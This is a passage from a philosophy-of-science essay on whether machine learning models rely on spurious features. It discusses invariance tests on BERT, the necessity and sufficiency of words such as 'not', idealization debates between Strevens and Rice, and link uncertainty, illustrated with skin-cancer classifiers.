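A penalty based on the wrong assumed direction can be less effective or even counterproductive. Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that they gave a misleading clue to the review's score, then trained BERT with a penalty for departing from the pattern implied by one direction or the other. Reversing the clue changed 1.4% of predictions with the matching penalty and at least 2.8% with the mismatched one. In another task, which used natural reviews, the mismatched penalty made BERT more sensitive to the feature it was supposed to ignore.

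An invariant model is not always the best one, either. Enthusiastic customers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A model that ignored everything enthusiasm affects would ignore that detail too. Veitch and colleagues call an association purely spurious when there is no such overlap. In that case, passing an invariance test is a reasonable requirement for a faithful model, but it is not one in general. Passing is never sufficient, because a classifier that labels every mole "benign" is perfectly invariant to ink.

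### Words that matter without settling the answer

Veitch and colleagues also tried their penalty on negation words in MultiNLI, where it raised worst-group accuracy. But negation is a strange thing to ignore. If a premise states that a difference compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and deleting "not" removes the contradiction. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that many features that researchers call spurious are like this. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation, here for a feature and a label y:

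necessity = P(changing the feature would change the label, given that the feature is present and the label is y)
sufficiency = P(adding the feature would make the label y, given that the feature is absent and the label is not y)

Necessity and sufficiency both concern the correct label, not a model's output. Suppose a researcher changes "not" in 20 contradictory sentence pairs, and the correct label changes in 18 of them. The word's necessity is then 0.9. If she adds "not" to 20 other pairs and five become contradictions, its sufficiency is 0.25. For a director's name in a film review, both values would be close to zero.

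Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, and acknowledge that almost every feature of language then counts as partly spurious. It may be clearer to describe the correlation, rather than the word, as spurious. The word "not" can legitimately signal contradiction, but crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by negating the premise, which makes "not" a stronger clue in the dataset than it should be. Like "not", a suppressor variable, such as the patient's sex in the blood-marker example, helps prediction only in combination with other information.

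A tester can replace the director's name and require the same output. If she replaces "not", a good model's output should often change, so an unchanged output may be the fault. She needs to know whether the model treats "not" as enough by itself for a contradiction. Testing this requires examples that contain "not" but have another label, and these necessarily differ in other words too. Tests of word overlap have the same difficulty. The table gives accuracy on sentence pairs that share most or all of their words, although the first sentence does not imply the second.

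| Model trained on MultiNLI | Such pairs from MultiNLI | Such pairs from HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 82.5% | 12.9% |
| RoBERTa-large | 93.6% | 56.2% |

HANS uses constructions, such as certain passives, that are rare in MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues therefore warn that a low score may come from unfamiliar grammar as well as from reliance on overlap. This plausibly explains RoBERTa's 56.2%. It explains BERT's result less well, because a model whose only problem was unfamiliar grammar should do about as well as guessing, and BERT nearly always answered "entailment".

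Their argument also changes what a tester should conclude from looking inside a network. When they erased word overlap from RoBERTa's representations, accuracy on the difficult pairs fell sharply. Erasing a planted "!!", which had no bearing on the correct answer, did little harm. They then trained RoBERTa on data in which neither feature predicted the label. A probe could still detect overlap as easily as before, but "!!" became harder to detect. A model that combines overlap with other evidence has to keep encoding it, so finding it there doesn't mean the training failed.

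*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) compares counterfactual invariance with another common requirement, that no single word should carry information about the label. Joshi and colleagues report that neither requirement implies the other, and they argue that a necessary word such as "not" rightly violates both.

Their definitions suit language, where changing a word can change the correct label, but they do not carry over directly to diagnosis. Smoothing the border of a melanoma in a photograph does not change the patient's disease, so every visible sign of the disease would have a necessity of zero. Someone testing a skin classifier would instead have to ask what a competent reader would have reason to believe from the edited photograph, and people have to judge that case by case.

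### Whether true and false parts can be separated

All these arguments assume that a faithful model should depend on what its target depends on. Strevens's criterion, which permits idealizations that misrepresent only what makes no difference, gives a good reason to think so. It explains why a false model such as the ideal gas law works and predicts where it will stop working.

To apply the criterion, scientists can correct a false assumption and check whether the result still holds. If they cannot correct it, they can build several models with different false assumptions and check whether all give the same result, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Robustness analysis needs care with neural networks. If 50 copies of a skin classifier trained with different random seeds agree, the result does not depend on the seed, but all 50 may have learned from the same inked photographs.

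On Strevens's view, passing a test for reliance on ink is necessary, because ink is not one of the factors that explain malignancy. Passing is not sufficient, because a model that ignores ink may still omit a real difference-maker or misuse one.

The philosopher Collin Rice rejects the picture of a model behind this view. In Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, he identifies three assumptions that it needs:

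- The real system divides into relevant and irrelevant features.
- The model divides into accurate and inaccurate parts.
- The accurate parts correspond to the relevant features, and the inaccurate parts distort only irrelevant ones.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* gives examples that seem to violate them. One is the lattice gas, a simple model of a fluid. Point particles on a hexagonal grid can move in only six directions. At each step they jump to the next node, and if the momenta of the particles at a node cancel, the particles turn by 60 degrees. No real fluid works this way, yet the model reproduces many patterns of real flow.

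Physicists explain phase transitions, such as boiling, by letting the number of particles approach infinity. With any finite number, the equations stay smooth and cannot produce the abrupt change. Rice argues that the false assumption of infinitely many particles concerns the process that causes the transition, so we cannot dismiss it as a distortion of something irrelevant.

Rice's biological case concerns eiders, Arctic ducks that dive for mussels. Dives yield the most in the middle of the foraging cycle, when currents are slack, but the ducks often dive most at the beginning and end. A 2010 study modelled a 372-minute tidal cycle minute by minute to calculate when a duck should dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice to gain the most energy. The model predicted the observed pattern best when it included digestion as well as tides and the yield of each dive. Rice says that, like most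 models of its kind, it assumes an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents and constant selection pressures. He concludes that it distorts natural selection, the process that is supposed to explain the behaviour.

A defender of Strevens can reply that the models distort less than Rice claims. Turning particles whose momenta cancel leaves the total momentum unchanged, as a real collision would. The duck model uses measured currents and estimates of energy use based on earlier observations, which are the difference-makers for why the ducks dive when they do. The assumptions about inheritance matter more for explaining how the behaviour spread. The infinite limit is harder to defend because the mathematics depends on it, but a defender could still argue that replacing a very large number of particles with an infinite one makes no observable difference.

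Philosophers have also weakened the criterion so that a model may omit or distort minor causes. Rice answers that his examples distort major ones.

With Robert Batterman, he proposes a different justification, universality. Systems that differ greatly in their details can behave alike on a large scale, as many fluids do. Physicists can sometimes prove this by renormalization, which repeatedly replaces a description with a coarser one that preserves the large-scale behaviour. Details that disappear along the way are irrelevant to that behaviour. A lattice gas can then help explain how real fluids flow because it belongs to the same class of systems, even though its parts match nothing in a fluid.

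For Rice, matching each part of a model to the world is neither necessary nor sufficient. But he still expects many of the model's dependencies to resemble the target's. A lattice gas is useful partly because its flow changes with viscosity and density much as a real fluid's does. Rice and Strevens therefore disagree more about tests of a model's internals than about tests of its inputs and outputs. If a researcher finds that a network's internal steps are unlike anything in the disease, the mismatch needs to be justified on Strevens's view but may not on Rice's.

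Universality does not justify a classifier's reliance on ink. If a clinic starts marking every mole, the classifier's output changes but the patients' disease does not, so the classifier misrepresents a dependency that matters to the user. A developer would also need an argument that the network belongs to the same universality class as melanoma. Renormalization provides such an argument for fluids, but nobody has a comparable one for skin disease.

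### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, emphasizes evidence that connects a model to its target. Her main example is again Schelling's model, which shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation. To give a how-actually explanation, which explains why actual cities are segregated, researchers need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves and that no other cause overrides them. Schelling published the model in 1971, and limited evidence of that kind appeared only in the early 1990s.

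Until then, the model had link uncertainty, however well people understood its workings. Sullivan argues that many of those workings do not matter, because Schelling's explanation would be the same whether he used coins on a checkerboard or a computer program. She infers that the opacity of neural networks is not the main obstacle to learning from them.

A test of reliance cannot remove link uncertainty, because it is evidence about the model alone. But it helps researchers decide what evidence to look for. If the test shows that a classifier responds to uneven colour, they can compare biopsies of moles that differ in colour. The classifier's accuracy alone would give them no particular connection to investigate. On Sullivan's view, tests of reliance are therefore useful but far from sufficient, and researchers do not have to trace every step of the computation.

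The comparison with Schelling's model has an obvious weakness, because Schelling invented the rule by which people move, whereas developers fit a classifier to photographs of real patients. Sullivan notes this difference herself in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, where she describes machine learning models as driven by data and not by theory or hypotheses.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that the toy-model analogy makes people expect too much explanation from machine learning. She compares machine learning models to phenomenological models, which, like Kepler's ellipses, describe a regularity without giving its mechanism. In her view, the data already connect a trained network to its target, and the network has found real informational dependencies. Researchers do not know the causal mechanisms behind those dependencies, so she speaks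 of mechanism uncertainty instead of link uncertainty.

The ink example shows why this proposal is attractive. Ink does carry information about melanoma, and a tester who knows that this information comes from a doctor's judgement can predict when the dependency will break. Detecting that the classifier relies on ink is a necessary first step towards finding that mechanism, but it is not sufficient, because the test would give the same result if skin biology linked the ink to melanoma.

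A supporter of Sullivan could answer that data from one clinic connect a model to that clinic's photographs, but perhaps not to melanoma elsewhere. It is then uncertain, in the way Sullivan describes, whether the network has found a regularity of the disease or of the clinic. The dispute is partly about what the phenomenon is. Both philosophers would have the tester look for evidence outside the network, though Jensen is more specific about what to look for.

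Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare machine learning models with phenomenological ones. They argue that the theory of a scientific field only weakly influences how developers build the machine learning models used in it. If this is right, medical theory does not support a successful network as physics supports the ideal gas law, and the tester has to supply the theory when she interprets the result. Some developers do use theory, however. Liu and colleagues, for example, used Newton's equation to choose an orbit network's context length.

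### From an accurate explanation to a claim about the world

Suppose that the model predicts perfectly and that researchers know exactly how it does so. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would still not show how the phenomenon works. They describe a chain with two links:

phenomenon ← model ← explanation of the model

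Reliability concerns the first link, between the model and the phenomenon, and researchers measure it by comparing the model's predictions with what happens. Faithfulness, in Oh and Jin's narrower sense, concerns the second link, between the explanation and the model, and means that the explanation describes the model correctly. Neither comparison examines the causes of the phenomenon, so improving reliability and faithfulness cannot establish what those causes are.

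For example, a correct explanation of the orbit networks that fitted ellipses would be that they compute ellipses. Neither this explanation nor the networks' accurate predictions would show that planets move by computing ellipses. A more detailed account of the networks' circuits would only describe the ellipse-fitting more fully.

Oh and Jin distinguish a strong reading of such explanations, on which the phenomenon has the structure found in the model, from a weak reading, on which the model only suggests a hypothesis. They argue that even the weak reading needs outside evidence, because an accurate explanation of the model will include accidental patterns in the training data that help it predict. This evidence can come from independent theory, from similar systems whose structure is known, or from experiments on the phenomenon itself. For the co-folding models, the physics simulations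 of mutated protein pockets provided it.

Some philosophers hold that a record of correct predictions is enough to justify belief in a model's output. Oh and Jin accept this for prediction but deny it for claims about mechanism. On their view, someone who only wants to know whether a mole is malignant could rely on the record alone. But in the results on underspecification, networks with equally good records disagreed on unfamiliar images, so a record justifies trust only in conditions like those in which developers compiled it.

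Oh and Jin's conclusion depends on which predictions count towards reliability. They define structure to include counterfactual organisation, or what would happen if something changed. If a model correctly predicted the outcome of every possible experiment on the phenomenon, its dependencies would match the target's, at least at the level of inputs and outcomes. Oh and Jin can accept this because they count experiments on the phenomenon among the outside premises. Their argument is strongest for models that developers have checked only against recorded data, as is usual in medicine.

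Tests of reliance belong to the second link. On this account, they are neither necessary for prediction nor sufficient for a claim about mechanism. They become necessary when someone wants to draw a hypothesis from what the model does, because a wrong description would attribute to the model a hypothesis it does not contain.

### Real features without a human concept

The philosopher Florian Boge worries that a network may succeed by using features of the phenomenon that are real but for which people have no concept. This counts against trusting a failed test, because someone who compares the network's evidence with a list of familiar signs could mistake a discovery for a shortcut.

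Several common tests are open to this error. A probe or a concept-based explanation detects only properties that the user can name. DeGrave and colleagues' audit of skin classifiers was similarly limited because it relied on dermatologists' descriptions. The human-likeness sense of "spurious" includes the error in its definition. Searching a network for familiar concepts with an unrestricted nonlinear map would not help either, since such a map can match the network to almost any algorithm.

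Testers can also misinterpret the effect of editing an input. Suppose a faint skin texture is a real early sign of melanoma, and the software that adds ink to an image also smooths away some of that texture. The classifier's output changes because it depends on the texture, but the tester attributes the change to the ink.

Despite Boge's worry, a suspicious feature may still be spurious. People cannot see the signs of race in chest X-rays or of magnet strength in breast scans, and a feature they cannot see may come from the disease, the patient or the machine. A model could therefore pass tests for ink, rulers and every other named cue while relying on a harmful feature that nobody has named. A faithful model might also fail a test that permits only familiar medical signs, because it may use signs of disease that people cannot see.

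Researchers can investigate a feature before they have named it. For example, they could measure a texture in new photographs from several cameras and check whether it predicts biopsy results among moles that look alike to dermatologists. If it did, pathologists could look for a cause in the tissue.
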